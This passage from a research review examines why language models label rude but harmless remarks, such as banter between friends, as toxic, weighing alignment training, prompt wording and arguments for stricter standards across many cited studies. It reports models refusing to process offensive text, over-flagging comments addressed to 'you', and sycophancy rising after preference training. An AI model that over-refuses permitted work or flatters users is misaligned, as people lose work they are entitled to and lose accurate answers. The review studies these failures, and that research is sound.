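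An automatic classifier generally rated the refused texts as more toxic than average. The share of texts about nationality was 1.63 times as high among the refusals as in the datasets, and the share about religion was 1.49 times as high. Swearing mattered less. Only about 20% of the refused texts in one dataset contained a swear word, and about 50% and 60% in the others. This fits poorly with the claim about friends, because much of the rudeness that friends enjoy is swearing and insults that don't refer to a protected group. If refusals indicate what alignment training has made models sensitive to, the effect should be larger for apparent hate speech than for banter.

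One objection to using any of this evidence is that a model can refuse or soften a text without judging it. Two studies support this objection. *LLM-based Semantic Augmentation for Harmful Content Detection* (2025) found that models asked to clean up or explain hateful text often censored it or declined. When the researchers added a separate field for the words that made a text hateful, the models listed them explicitly, even where their explanations avoided strong language. The models could evidently recognise the offensive words and write them out when the task required it.

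van Nuenen (2026), in *Recognition Without Authorization*, compared four models' advice with the top-voted human advice on 11,565 posts to a Reddit forum about relationships. The models identified many of the same problems as people did. But where the forum largely agreed that the poster should leave, often because of abuse or a threat to safety, the models recommended leaving about half as often. Here the aligned models were milder than people, not stricter. The forum rewards blunt advice, so some of the gap reflects its own habits, and van Nuenen treats safety training as only one plausible contributor.

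The reply to the objection is that refusals depend on some internal assessment of the text. *Optimus* (2025) relies on this to turn the refusals of LLaMA-2-Chat, a heavily safety-trained model, into a toxicity classifier. If training makes a model refuse at a lower level of toxicity, it might plausibly make the model label text as toxic at a lower level too.

This reply has some force, but it doesn't establish the claim, because a model can assess a text accurately and still follow an over-cautious rule about what to do next. Im and colleagues' remedy suggests that this often happens. When they translated English hate speech into Chinese, had GPT-4o mini detoxify it and translated the result back, refusals fell from 11.78% to 1.09%. If the refusals came from a settled judgement about the content, they should have fallen less, although the translation may have softened some texts, and safety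 training may work less well in Chinese. Refusals and softening are good reasons to suspect over-strict labels, but they don't measure the labels directly.

### The same model at different stages of training

The developers of OLMo, a family of open models, release versions from several stages of training, so researchers can compare a model before and after alignment to see what alignment changed. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) used these versions to trace a bias towards harmless options, including in text on the user's side of a conversation.

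In OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct, the bias stayed flat from the base model through training on example answers, then rose sharply when the developers trained the model on preference comparisons. A sister model, Think, went through the same sequence of stages but stayed near the base level throughout. The main difference seems to be that the comparisons for Instruct ranked chat replies, while those for Think ranked stronger reasoning above weaker reasoning.

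This is the best available evidence for the causal part of the argument. The change appears at a particular stage of training, is linked to comparisons about how an assistant should behave, and shows up outside the assistant's own replies. But the evidence concerns a preference between options, and it isn't obvious which label counts as the harmless option when a friend has made a rude joke.

Preference training can also have side effects that no rater asked for. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the smaller OLMo 3 7B became more than twice as likely to agree sycophantically with users after this stage. In one part of the training data, the preferred replies came from a large model and the rejected ones from a much smaller model. Training on that part alone increased sycophantic agreement more than training on pairs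 judged by a GPT model. Over-strictness could likewise come from whichever model wrote the preferred replies. Alignment training would then cause the over-strictness, but not because raters dislike rudeness.

Other studies disagree about which stage matters, or find little change:

- *Value Drifts* (2025) traced the values that Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models expressed and found that training on example answers mostly set them. Preference training rarely changed them much afterwards.
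- *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) measured how often OLMo 2 1B preferred stereotyped sentences to less stereotyped ones. The rate was 59.1% after the example answers, 59.9% after preference training and 59.4% near the end.

These findings are compatible with the OLMo 3 result, because values, stereotypes and a preference for harmless options are different things. But they make it risky to assume that every kind of bias grows with each training stage. Only a test on acceptability labels can show whether those labels change over training in the same way as the preference for harmless options or as the stereotypes.

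The type of later training can also matter. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) compared Instruct and Think versions of OLMo on whether a person should report a crime by someone more or less close to them. The differences were uneven, but the type of training and the size of the model sometimes affected the gap between judgements of what is right and predictions of what people would do.

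Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, asked models to estimate what share of people would apply a label, such as "hate speech", and compared the estimates with the real shares. They tested pairs of models built from the same base model, one an ordinary aligned model and the other trained for long reasoning. Reasoning training typically rewards correct answers to mathematics and programming problems, which have a single right answer.

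On the texts that divided people most, the reasoning models did better in only 18% of the comparisons across five datasets. In a sample of cases where two of the models diverged, the reasoning model usually assumed that everyone would apply the guidelines the same way, whereas the ordinary aligned model considered people's different backgrounds. That assumption would be a problem for judging speech between friends, where much of the disagreement comes from differences in background and relationship.

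The results for hate speech alone were more mixed. On the most divisive posts from the social network Gab, the reasoning models' estimates were off by 22 percentage points on average. The ordinary models were off by 21 points when told to reason step by step and 23 when not. On a random sample of posts, the reasoning models were the most accurate, off by 18 points compared with 20 and 23 for the ordinary models. These averages don't show whether the models expected too many or too few people to call a post hateful. The study shows that the type of training affects how well a model represents disagreement, but it included no base models, so it doesn't show that alignment makes models stricter.

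How a model labels toxicity can also be hard to change. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, found that definitions, examples and other prompt improvements corrected only 34.8% of nine models' initial labelling errors. All nine had already been through instruction training, so the resistance to correction could date from pretraining.

### An experiment that would settle the cause

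None of these studies compared how a base model and its aligned versions label the same comments in the same settings. Such a comparison is feasible. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) notes that few developers release models from every training stage, but names OLMo as an exception, with a base version and three later ones in two sizes.

Researchers could take about 400 remarks, most of them rude, and place each one in several settings: said to a close friend, to a stranger, by a teacher to a pupil, and in a parliamentary speech. They should choose the remarks at random or by human ratings, not by the ratings of the models being tested. The wording should stay the same across settings, because Yue found in *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) that all seven language models tested flagged harmless comments containing "you", which is common in banter,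 too often.

People from a single population would rate every combination of remark and setting, with perhaps 20 ratings for each. Every version of the model would then answer the same question after seeing the same few worked examples, which help a base model give usable answers. The researchers would record the probabilities of "acceptable" and "unacceptable" rather than just the chosen word. They would also ask half the questions in reverse form, in case training has made the model more inclined to say yes.

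For remark c in setting s, they could then fit this equation separately at each stage:

model's log-odds of "unacceptable" = a + b × W(c) + k × S(c, s)

W(c) is the log-odds that people call the remark unacceptable, averaged over the settings. S(c, s) is how far a particular setting moves people's judgement from that average. A model that matched people perfectly would have a = 0, b = 1 and k = 1. A positive a means the model tends to reject remarks on which people are evenly split, and a k below 1 means it adjusts too little for the setting.

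| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| a rises during alignment; b and k stay the same | Alignment causes a uniform shift towards strictness |
| k falls during alignment; b stays the same | Alignment reduces sensitivity to setting |
| b and k both rise; a stays the same | The model has become better at answering the question |
| a is already high in the base model and doesn't rise | The strictness comes from pretraining |

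The experiment doesn't need to be large, because every version of the model judges the same remarks. Suppose it uses 400 remarks between friends, all of which people accept, and the share that the model rejects rises from 20% to 30% after alignment. If the two versions label 80 of the remarks differently, that rise is more than four standard errors, which is too large to attribute to chance.

A jump in strictness at one stage would not show which part of the training data caused it. Researchers could test this by taking the model after it has been trained on example answers and training two copies on preference comparisons, one with the full set and one without any comparisons about rudeness or harm. If only the copy trained on the full set became stricter about remarks between friends, that would be strong evidence that the raters' preferences were the cause. If both became equally strict,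 a more likely cause would be a general habit of the models that wrote the preferred replies. OLMo's training text is mostly English, so the first test would need English remarks and English-speaking raters. To learn about Icelandic, researchers would have to repeat the test with another model.

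## The view that definitions, instructions and missing context explain the gap

A rival explanation is that the false alarms come from the prompt rather than the model's training. The prompt may define toxicity more broadly than people had in mind. It may leave out who is speaking to whom, so the model has to guess, and "strangers" is a sensible guess on a public website. Or the answer scale may have a cut-off that people would put somewhere else. If any of these is the cause, a better prompt would remove the false alarms without retraining the model. This view is much easier to test than the alignment view because anyone can rewrite a prompt and run the same comments again.

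### A broader question than people answered

The definition can make a large difference. Yue used two sets of conversations, one from Reddit and one from the social network Gab, in which people had labelled hate speech. Yue asked Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 whether each comment was toxic and whether it was hate speech.

| | Reddit | Gab |
|---|---|---|
| Comments people call hate speech | 23.6% | 43.3% |
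| Comments Haiku calls toxic | 47.6% | 63.6% |
| Comments Haiku calls hate speech | 14.8% | 41.0% |
| False alarm rate, toxicity question | 33.1% | 37.5% |
| False alarm rate, hate speech question | 5.8% | 12.6% |

The narrower question cut the false alarm rate by more than four fifths on Reddit and by two thirds on Gab. It also left Haiku flagging fewer comments than people did on both sites. Judging by these figures, Haiku missed about 56% of the hate speech on Reddit and 22% on Gab, so on Reddit it went from looking far too strict to looking too lenient. Many of the original "false alarms" were not errors, since an insult can be toxic without being hateful. If a researcher scored toxicity labels against hate speech labels, much of the strictness they found would come from their choice of question.

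This can't be the whole story, because Yue also gave the models exactly the question that people had answered.

### Where the cut-off falls

That test used Civil Comments, a public collection of comments posted under news articles. Crowd workers read each of the 1.25 million comments on its own and rated it "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" or "not toxic". A comment counts as toxic if at least half of its raters chose "very toxic" or "toxic", and 7.6% of the comments met that threshold. Haiku was given the same four options and the raters' definitions, and it labeled 22% of the comments toxic. The larger Claude Sonnet 5.5 labeled 27% of a 5% sample toxic.

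The models were much stricter than the crowd even with the same definition and answer options, but this result depends on which answers count as toxic. If only "very toxic" counts, Haiku's flag rate (the share of comments it labels toxic) drops from 22% to 0.9%. The crowd's rate was 7.6%, which no cut-off on this scale reproduces. A cut-off can be arbitrary even when it seems natural. Yue flagged a comment if Qwen2.5 7B, an open model, gave the two toxic answers a combined probability above one half, and this produced a flag rate of 57%.

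To match flag rates, Yue had Haiku rate each comment in the 5% sample from 0 to 100, then flagged the highest-rated comments until there were as many as people had called toxic. This fully corrects for a uniform shift in the ratings, because such a shift leaves the comments in the same order. It doesn't help if the model ranks the wrong comments highest, because those comments are still flagged first.

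The table shows both versions of Haiku for 1,000 comments, of which people call 75 toxic. The last column follows from the kappa of 0.31 between Haiku's matched labels and the crowd's.

| Per 1,000 comments | Haiku, own cut-off | Haiku, matched flag rate |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 223 | 75 |
| Flagged, and toxic to people | 49 | 27 |
| False alarms | 174 | 48 |
| Misses | 26 | 48 |

Matching removed 126 of the 174 false alarms but nearly doubled the misses. The reduction in false alarms can't be attributed to the cut-off alone, because the 0–100 rating also used Perspective's definition of toxicity instead of the one the raters had.

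False alarms and misses are equal in the last column because the model and the crowd flag the same number of comments. If each flags 75 and they agree on 27, each flags 48 that the other doesn't. A model at a matched flag rate therefore cannot be too strict on average, though it can be too strict about some comments and equally lenient about others. Ordinary disagreement explains only some of this, since a single crowd rater reaches a kappa of 0.43, compared with 0.31 for Haiku and 0.33 for Sonnet.

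For speech between friends, the result depends on whether researchers match the model's rejection rate to people's overall or within each setting. Suppose they put the same 100 remarks in two settings, and people reject 10 when said to a friend and 50 when said to a stranger. A model that ignores the setting rejects 45 in each. If researchers raise its cut-off until it rejects 60 in total, as people do, it rejects 30 in each setting, which is still three times as many as people reject between friends. Matching within each setting would bring the model to 10 and 50 and hide its failure to account for the setting.

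### Comments addressed to "you"

The ranking error that Yue found concerns direct address. Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, and called the same sentence with "they" instead of "you" not toxic. Among comments that the crowd considered harmless, its false alarm rate climbed steeply with the number of second-person words:

| | No second-person word | Four or more |
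|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 12.1% | 50.9% |
| Sonnet | 16.5% | 51.5% |
| A single crowd rater | 5.9% | 10.0% |

Comments that say "you" might simply be ruder, so Yue edited the pronouns to test their effect. In one test, changing "you" to "they" by a fixed rule in deep-thread replies that fewer than 20% of raters had called toxic cut the share Haiku flagged from 28.4% to 19.5%. Changing "they" to "you" in other harmless replies raised the share flagged from 9.8% to 14.6%. Paraphrases that kept the tone gave much the same result as the fixed rule.

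Some of the flagged comments are less innocent than the one about the article. No rater called "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child" toxic, but a reader could reasonably agree with Haiku's label. However, the pattern was just as strong among comments that no rater had marked as at all toxic or insulting. Among these, Haiku wrongly flagged 8.3% of comments with no second-person words and 42.9% of comments with at least four.

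The skew remains when the flag rate is matched. All seven models then had a false alarm rate 3.3 to 5.1 times as high on comments with at least four second-person words as on comments with none, while the ratio for the single rater, from the figures above, is 1.7. This skew is enough to distort research on how arguments develop. Replies deeper in a thread contain "you" more often, so Haiku's labels show toxicity rising by 0.93 percentage points per reply level, while the crowd's labels show it falling by 0.12 points. About a third of that distortion remains at a matched flag rate.

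The skew makes harmless banter more likely to be flagged, but it explains only a small part of the overall strictness. Rewriting every "you" in the 5% sample lowered Haiku's false alarm rate from 18.8% to 15.8%. The skew can also arise without alignment training. Detoxify, an older classifier trained on Jigsaw's data, had a ratio of 3.2 at a matched flag rate, although it flagged harmless comments containing "you" only 2.9 percentage points more often than other harmless comments. The difference for Haiku at its own cut-off was 16.3 points, partly because Haiku flagged many more comments overall.

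### Ordinary errors in tolerant settings

Even errors that have nothing to do with the setting can make a model look strict about friends. Say a model has the same false alarm rate f and miss rate m everywhere. In a setting where people reject a share p of remarks, the model rejects

f + (1 − f − m) × p

Yue proves a general version of this for trends within threads. Errors that don't depend on a comment's place in the conversation shrink the differences that people see, but they can't create or reverse a difference as long as the model flags toxic comments more often than harmless ones.

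This example applies Haiku's error rates on the news comments, f = 0.188 and m = 0.35, to the invented shares from before. Between friends, people reject 10% of remarks and the model rejects 23%. Between strangers, people reject 50% and the model rejects 42%. The model seems too strict between friends and too lenient between strangers, although its error rates are the same in both settings.

A fair test should therefore compare false alarm rates across settings rather than the share of remarks rejected. If the model makes only ordinary errors, its false alarm rate is the same between friends as between strangers. If it has lost sensitivity to the setting, the rate is higher between friends, because people accept many remarks from friends that they would reject from strangers.

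### Supplying the missing context

The crowd workers had labelled each news comment without seeing the comment it answered. Other researchers later collected labels for 9,903 of the replies from people who saw both comments. These people called 1.2% of the replies toxic, while the original raters had called 7.2% toxic. Some of the drop may be due to using different raters, but the result suggests that people are much less likely to call a reply toxic when they can follow the conversation.

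Showing the models the earlier comment did not have the same effect. Haiku's tendency to flag deeper replies grew from 1.29 to 1.59 points per level above the trend in the crowd's labels. When both comments contained "you", its false alarm rate rose from 36% for first replies to 50% for replies at least five levels down. Changing the pronouns in both comments removed only a quarter of the distortion in replies where either comment addressed somebody, so Haiku was responding to more than the word "you". Provocation did reduce flagging slightly. When given the earlier comment, Haiku flagged 69% of toxic replies to toxic comments and 73% of toxic replies to civil ones. There was no such gap when it was given only the replies.

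*Large Language Models for Toxic Language Detection in Low-Resource Balkan Languages* (Muminovic and Kadric Muminovic, 2025) gives a fuller count of how added context changes both false positives and false negatives. The researchers themselves labelled 4,500 Serbian, Croatian and Bosnian comments from YouTube and TikTok after watching the videos. Four models then labelled the same comments, once from the comment alone and once with a short description of the video.

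| Model | False alarm rate, comment alone | With description | Miss rate, comment alone | With description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15.1% | 21.2% | 35.3% | 20.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 4.8% | 41.8% | 30.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.0% | 13.8% | 39.7% | 21.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.8% | 7.5% | 48.3% | 37.4% |

Without the description, the models were too lenient. The researchers labelled 51% of the comments toxic, while GPT-4.1 labelled 32% toxic. The description made every model stricter and more accurate overall, because missed toxic comments fell by more than false alarms rose. One comment read, "Why did they elect a sick person?" All four models labelled it non-toxic until the description showed that it referred to a politician who had struggled during an interview. The description could also mislead the models. Only when given a description of the match did two of them label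 as toxic a joke that a footballer deserved veteran status for a tactical foul.

These results don't fit the idea that models are strict because they lack context. But a description of a video mostly shows whom a comment is mocking, which gives a model more reason to flag the comment. Information that two people are old friends should give it less reason. The reference labels were also fairly strict, since the researchers' definition of toxic language covered sarcastic jabs and demeaning jokes.

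Tests that vary information about the speaker bear more directly on the claim about friends. Davidson (2025), in *Multimodal large language models can make context-sensitive hate speech evaluations*, ran such a test using conjoint experiments, a method from survey research. Models and 1,854 people judged simulated social media posts against a hate speech policy. The posts varied in features such as whether they contained a slur and who appeared to have written them. The effect of a feature is the share of posts flagged when it is present minus the share flagged when it is absent, averaged over the other features. Researchers can then compare a feature's effect on people's judgments with its effect on a model's.

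Context affected the larger models' decisions much as it affected people's. An earlier version, *Auditing multimodal large language models for context-aware content moderation*, reports that the author's race affected GPT-4o's decisions about whether racist language or a reclaimed slur broke the policy. Prompting could make models more sensitive to context but could not eliminate its effect. Biases about demographic groups and particular words remained, especially in smaller models. The tests covered GPT-4o, Gemini and several open models. Davidson's replication archive, *multimodal-llms-for-content-moderation-replication*, has folders for versions of the posts without faces or names, but users must generate the images themselves.

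GPT-4o and Gemini had both gone through alignment training, so their use of social context is good evidence that the training didn't destroy this ability. It is weaker evidence about strictness, because a model whose flagging rate was 20 points higher than people's under every condition would show the same feature effects. The author's identity is also different from the relationship between two people, and none of the posts was a private remark to a friend.

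In a companion experiment, *AI reasoning effort mirrors human decision time on content moderation tasks* (Davidson, 2025) found that three models reasoned at greater length about the cases on which people took longer. The models and people apparently find the same cases hard, but this doesn't show whether the models lean strict or lenient on them. Naming the setting doesn't always make much difference. In *ContextAdapt* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2026), 12 models chose the appropriate action 89.1% of the time when the scenario named the profession and 88.1% when it didn't, although those scenarios tested honesty, autonomy and confidentiality rather than judgements of speech.

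### A lenient rule and the model's own default

If broad definitions were the main problem, adding a rule to the prompt that explicitly permits mild rudeness should fix it. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) wrote such a rule in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*. A text broke it only if offensive or otherwise sensitive expressions were explicit, repeated, severe or dominant. The rule allowed mild, brief or incidental ones, as well as swearing for emphasis. Two other rules did not depend on wording. A text broke one if the writer endorsed or urged harmful behaviour, and the other if it gave practical instructions for such behaviour. Four models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, applied each rule separately to texts from four moderation datasets.

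On a sample of 20,000 news comments from Civil Comments, the models labelled only 57% to 63% of texts correctly under the lenient rule, though they caught 83% to 94% of those that broke it. Each model must therefore have done worse on permitted texts than it did overall, wrongly flagging more than 37% of them. Accuracy on the other three datasets was higher, between 64% and 90%. The permitted texts that at least one model flagged include "Life is a bitch but every dog has its day" and a complaint about a bad film.

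A strict default overriding a lenient instruction could explain this result, but the same models were lenient about intentions. Gemini missed 75% of the news comments that broke the rule about intentions, and GPT-5.2 missed 67%. When the rules about intentions and instructions called for different labels, the models got both labels right only 6% to 53% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. Llama 3.1 70B, for instance, labeled a question about getting away with murder as if it gave instructions for murder. The models seem to start from a general impression of how harmful a text is, and the stated rule only partly replaces it. This makes them too strict when a text contains swearing and too lenient when hostility is worded politely.

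The reference labels are a reason for caution. GPT-4.1 scored each text from 0 to 10 for sensitive expressions, and the researchers treated anything above 2 as breaking the lenient rule. To check these labels, they had five people judge 200 of the texts. The majority agreed with the labels 82% of the time, but pairs of them agreed only 70% of the time on average, apparently because people interpret "mild" and "incidental" differently.

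The people also had longer guidelines than the models, which were given a two-sentence rule. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, people who got only a short definition agreed with each other no more than people who got none. The prompt may also have encouraged caution by telling the model to act as a "content safety analyst" and offering the labels "safe" and "unsafe". A supporter of the wording view can fairly say that the rule was still not clear enough.

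Yue's attempts to correct Haiku by instruction weaken that defence. Telling Haiku that addressing someone is not by itself toxic increased the false rise in toxicity with reply depth by 0.26 points per level. Letting it reason at length before answering increased the rise by 0.83. Eight worked examples raised its kappa with the crowd slightly, from 0.25 to 0.27, but also made the false rise steeper. In another study, Jradi, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2026) found that assigning a model a demographic persona made it less confident but did not bring it closer to people's ratings of hate speech.

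### How much strictness survives a better question

If the wording of the question makes a model too strict, better wording should fix the problem. Wording cannot be the whole explanation if the model still rejects too much after being given a clear definition, a named setting and a cut-off that matches the rate at which people flag speech. None of these studies met all three conditions at once, so how much of the explanation still holds depends on which condition a study met.

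When Haiku was asked the same question as the raters, its false alarm rate on news comments was still roughly two to three times that of a single rater. Matching Haiku's flag rate to the raters' lowered its false alarm rate from 18.8% to about 5%. The remaining false alarms reflect disagreement about which comments are toxic, and direct address is one identifiable cause. On Reddit and Gab, the right definition alone removed the excess flags, but Haiku still flagged harmless comments containing "you" more often than other harmless comments, by 2.9 points on Reddit and 5.9 points on Gab. The largest remaining figure, the 37% or more under the lenient rule, depends on where GPT-4.1 and the researchers drew the line.

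Differences between models also suggest a cause other than the question they were asked. According to the Annenberg School for Communication, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation service treated slurs as harmful even in sentences that praised the group, while other systems seemed to go by the overall sentiment. Since all the systems judged the same sentences, they must have had different standards.

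Unclear wording and alignment training could both contribute to the gap, because a model given a vague prompt falls back on a default that alignment training may have set. Better prompts can show when the strictness appears, but not where it came from. Every language model in these experiments had already gone through instruction or alignment training.

The wording view also explains less of the Icelandic result than one might expect. GPT-4o mini had the conversation and a named setting. Neither the model nor the volunteers had a definition of "acceptable". They used different answer scales, but most of the selected comments came from the extremes of the model's scale, where the exact position of the cut-off matters least.

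## The view that a stricter standard is justified

A model may be right to reject a remark that people accept, although the explanations so far treat this as an error. The people who labeled the remark may not represent their community, the remark may hurt someone other than the labelers, and a whole community can be wrong about what it tolerates.

Two cases help test how far these objections go. In the first, a man tells an old friend, "You useless arse, you've booked the wrong weekend again," and the friend laughs. The joke is coarse, but it concerns nobody outside the conversation. In the second, the man blames the hotel for the mix-up and calls its owners an ethnic slur. Nobody present belongs to that group, and the friend laughs again. Suppose annotators rate both remarks acceptable between close friends and a model rates both unacceptable.

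### Too few annotators, or the wrong ones

A reference label is an estimate of what a community thinks, often based on very few people. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) treat this as a statistical problem of estimating the share of a group that would call a comment toxic. For 120 online comments, they calculated this share from the answers of more than 50 American women and more than 50 American men per comment, plus about 15 non-binary people. They then asked models, and other people who had not seen those answers, to guess the percentages. For women's judgements, one guess from a model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own answers.

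A model can be as accurate as a small panel, measured by squared error, while being 20 points too strict every time. If 30% of a group would call a comment toxic, one member's answer, counted as 1 or 0, has an expected squared error of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 as an estimate of that share. Averaging the answers of k members divides the error by k, so five members have an expected error of about 0.04. A model that always answers 50% has about the same error, 0.2² = 0.04.

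Individual annotators' errors largely cancel out over many comments, but a constant bias doesn't. In the Icelandic study, most comments about close friends had a label from only one volunteer. This makes each label unreliable and inflates both false alarms and misses, but it doesn't make the volunteers as a whole look too tolerant. Only a skewed selection of volunteers could do that, and the Icelandic selection probably skewed toward less tolerant people.

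Amin and colleagues found that people were too tolerant in one respect: they tended to underestimate what share of a group would find a comment toxic. Some models overestimated it, which Amin and colleagues suggest could come from cautious safety training. But the Icelandic labels, like many others, record annotators' own views, not their guesses about other people's.

The paper also compares models before and after post-training, the stage that includes alignment training. In predicting women's judgements, the base version of Gemma 3 12B was off by 0.9 percentage points on average and the post-trained version by 9.8. For Ministral 3 14B, the figures were 1.7 and 9.2. The post-trained models' answers varied much less, so their individual guesses were still more accurate overall. These figures don't show whether the models' estimates were too high or too low, but Amin and colleagues consider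 them consistent with safety training that pushes toxicity estimates upwards. If so, the added strictness moved the models' average estimates further from the women's judgements.

Models also do worse on some groups than on others. In tests with GPT-OSS 120B, errors generally grew as the group became less common or more narrowly defined. People were better than several models at telling which comments men and non-binary people would judge differently. Two old friends with their own running jokes are a very narrow group, so models may be especially likely to misjudge what they say to each other.

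Different models can also share a mistake, so consulting several isn't always a safeguard. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Americans rated mumbling at the cinema 4.0 out of 9 for appropriateness, while the four models' estimates fell between 1.0 and 1.9. The paper's tentative explanation is that people generally disapprove of mumbling, but it is the considerate way to talk during a film. Friendly insults are similar, because people generally disapprove of the words but the setting makes them harmless.

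A better sample of annotators could be more tolerant of the coarse joke or less. There is reason to expect them to judge the slur more strictly, because a small panel will often include nobody from the insulted group. If that group makes up 10% of the population, a random panel of three will include none of its members 73% of the time, and a panel of five 59% of the time.

### The people a remark is about

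Even a representative panel can outvote the people a slur insults. Suppose 90% of the insulted group object to it, as do 30% of everyone else. If the group is 10% of the population, 36% of people object overall. A random panel of five will then call the slur acceptable by majority vote about three times out of four, and a model's rejection of it will count as a false alarm.

Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, studied this kind of outvoting with 16,221 Americans' ratings of 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Raters scored each comment's toxicity from 0 to 4 and said whether it should be allowed or removed, or whether that depended on the context. Among people rating the same comments, the predicted probability of wanting a comment removed was 0.33 for women and 0.30 for men. It was 0.39 for Asian raters, 0.35 for Black raters and 0.33 for Hispanic raters, all higher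 than for white raters. Women and Asian raters wanted more comments removed even though they did not rate them as more toxic.

Chen and Lee then simulated moderation teams of 20 raters, each with a chosen demographic mix. For each comment, they randomly picked one team member who had rated it and applied that person's decision. For each group of users, they calculated how much the removals lowered average toxicity, as rated by that group. They repeated this 2,000 times for each mix.

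As the share of men on the team rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction in toxicity for women fell from 22.5% to 12%. A team that matched the US population reduced toxicity slightly more for women than for men, but it did not protect all groups equally. Across that team and three others based on real groups, such as Reddit's moderators, Black users got a reduction of only 10.6% to 13.5%, the lowest of any racial group. Lesbian, gay and bisexual users got 9.3% to 11.4%, compared with 14% to 18% for other users. The gap closed only when lesbian, gay and bisexual people made up about 40% of the team, or about 70% when a majority of five decided each comment. The same problem could affect the majority votes that researchers use to score models.

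This is good evidence that a majority's standard can leave a minority less protected, but it doesn't show that the people targeted by a remark suffer from it. The simulation measures perceived toxicity and groups people by their identity without checking whom each comment was about. The differences between groups are also modest, and could hardly explain why Claude Haiku flagged about three times as many news comments as the crowd did.

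The coarse joke insulted the friend it was told to, and he laughed. He may have laughed to avoid a scene, and someone who knew that one friend regularly bullied the other would have reason for concern. But concern about one friendship doesn't justify rejecting coarse jokes between friends in general.

The slur insults people who were never asked whether they mind. How much this matters depends on where the friends are talking. Members of the group may well read it in a public comment section, but they won't in a private chat. The objection to private use therefore has to rest on slower harms, such as the friends becoming used to contempt for the group and treating its members worse. Chen and Lee studied only public comments, so their results are not evidence about private chats.

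Making a model stricter about everything is also a poor way to protect minorities. Chen and Lee cite research that found algorithms and users disproportionately flagged people's descriptions of the racism they had experienced as toxic, and that seeing these descriptions suppressed weakened Black users' sense of belonging.

### Norms that nobody should follow

One can also accept that a norm is widely shared and still refuse to apply it. Vicsek, Zajko and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-cultural challenges in generative AI*, make this argument about homophobia. They distinguish normative cultural relativism, which judges conduct only by the standards of a person's own culture, from a human rights approach, which respects cultural beliefs only as far as they don't lead to rights violations. They object that relativism offers no way to challenge harmful practices and that it assumes people consent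 to their culture, when coercion and propaganda may have shaped it.

To see which approach chatbots followed, they sent eight hostile statements, such as "I am of the view that being gay is wrong", to ChatGPT 3.5 and Google's Bard in February 2024. They sent each chatbot every statement alone and with each of four user backgrounds, ten times per version, for 800 replies in total. They then measured the share of words in the replies that fell into various categories.

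| Share of words in the replies | No background | Russia | Saudi Arabia | Orthodox Christian | Conservative Muslim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: explicit support for LGBTQ+ people | 14% | 11% | 9% | 8% | 8% |
| Bard: explicit support for LGBTQ+ people | 54% | 54% | 53% | 28% | 28% |
| ChatGPT: cultural relativism | 13% | 17% | 18% | 11% | 24% |
| Bard: support based on human rights | 20% | 24% | 24% | 6% | 5% |

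Both chatbots became much less supportive of LGBTQ+ people when the user mentioned a religion, and ChatGPT also became less supportive when the user mentioned a country. Explicit support for anti-LGBTQ+ opinions still stayed below 2% throughout. Vicsek and colleagues conclude that developers who adapt chatbots to different cultures should treat human rights as a limit on that adaptation.

These were replies to users from two outdated chatbots, so they are weak evidence of how current models label comments. They are still some evidence against the idea that alignment training makes a model apply one standard everywhere, because both chatbots had guardrails against offensive content but changed their answers to suit the user's background.

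The moral argument doesn't depend on the chatbot results. Its critics say that human rights are a Western standard imposed on everyone else. Vicsek and colleagues reply, following the political scientist Jack Donnelly, that these rights arose from modern social, economic and political changes rather than from uniquely Western traditions. They add that Western governments' misuse of the language of rights doesn't make the rights less valid. This is a reasonable defence of a limit on what a platform should tolerate, which is much narrower than a general preference for politeness.

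The appeal to human rights gives no reason to reject the coarse joke, which violates nobody's rights. Freedom of expression and privacy are also human rights, and both are reasons to leave the friends alone. The case for rejecting the slur is stronger, because the slur expresses contempt for people over their ethnicity. But that case is weaker when the slur is used in a private conversation, which the same rights protect, than when it is used in public.

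### The same label for different reasons

All three arguments are about particular harms or people. They justify a model's strictness only if the model rejects remarks for something like those reasons, and agreement between its labels and people's can't establish that. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) asked people and models to judge 500 short moral scenarios and, for most types of scenario, to choose their reasons from a fixed list. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority verdict of three annotators 88% to 89% of the time, but their reasons matched much less well.

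In one scenario, the question is "Aren't you supposed to pay with cash at the toll booth?" and the excuse is "No because I stole this car." Every annotator and every model rejected the excuse, but two of the three annotators labeled it irrelevant to the toll, while all the models labeled it morally wrong. Across the scenarios about excuses, too, the annotators' most common reason was "irrelevant" (38%), while the leading models' was "morally wrong" (57%). In judging everyday wrongdoing, those models cited disrespect more often than people did, and broken promises and dishonesty less often.

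A model could agree with people that a slur is unacceptable, but because the word is rude and not because it degrades a group. The model would look well aligned on slurs, but it would also reject a coarse joke for being rude. It might also accept a politely worded insult to the same group, which would be unacceptable under the arguments about targets and rights. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested had much the same weakness.

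In another of Machidon and colleagues' scenarios, someone who sold a customer a nice truck expects the customer to recommend him. All the annotators found this expectation reasonable, but the three leading models didn't. The paper suggests that models look for a more formal entitlement than people do. If so, models may also undervalue the unspoken understandings that let friends insult each other.

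These differences are small, and the study is limited. Its annotators came from a pool of five people with a broadly Central European background, and the reason a model gives may not be what produced its verdict. Still, the differences show that a model's correct judgment of a slur is only weak evidence that it will judge a joke correctly.

### Reporting a norm and improving on it

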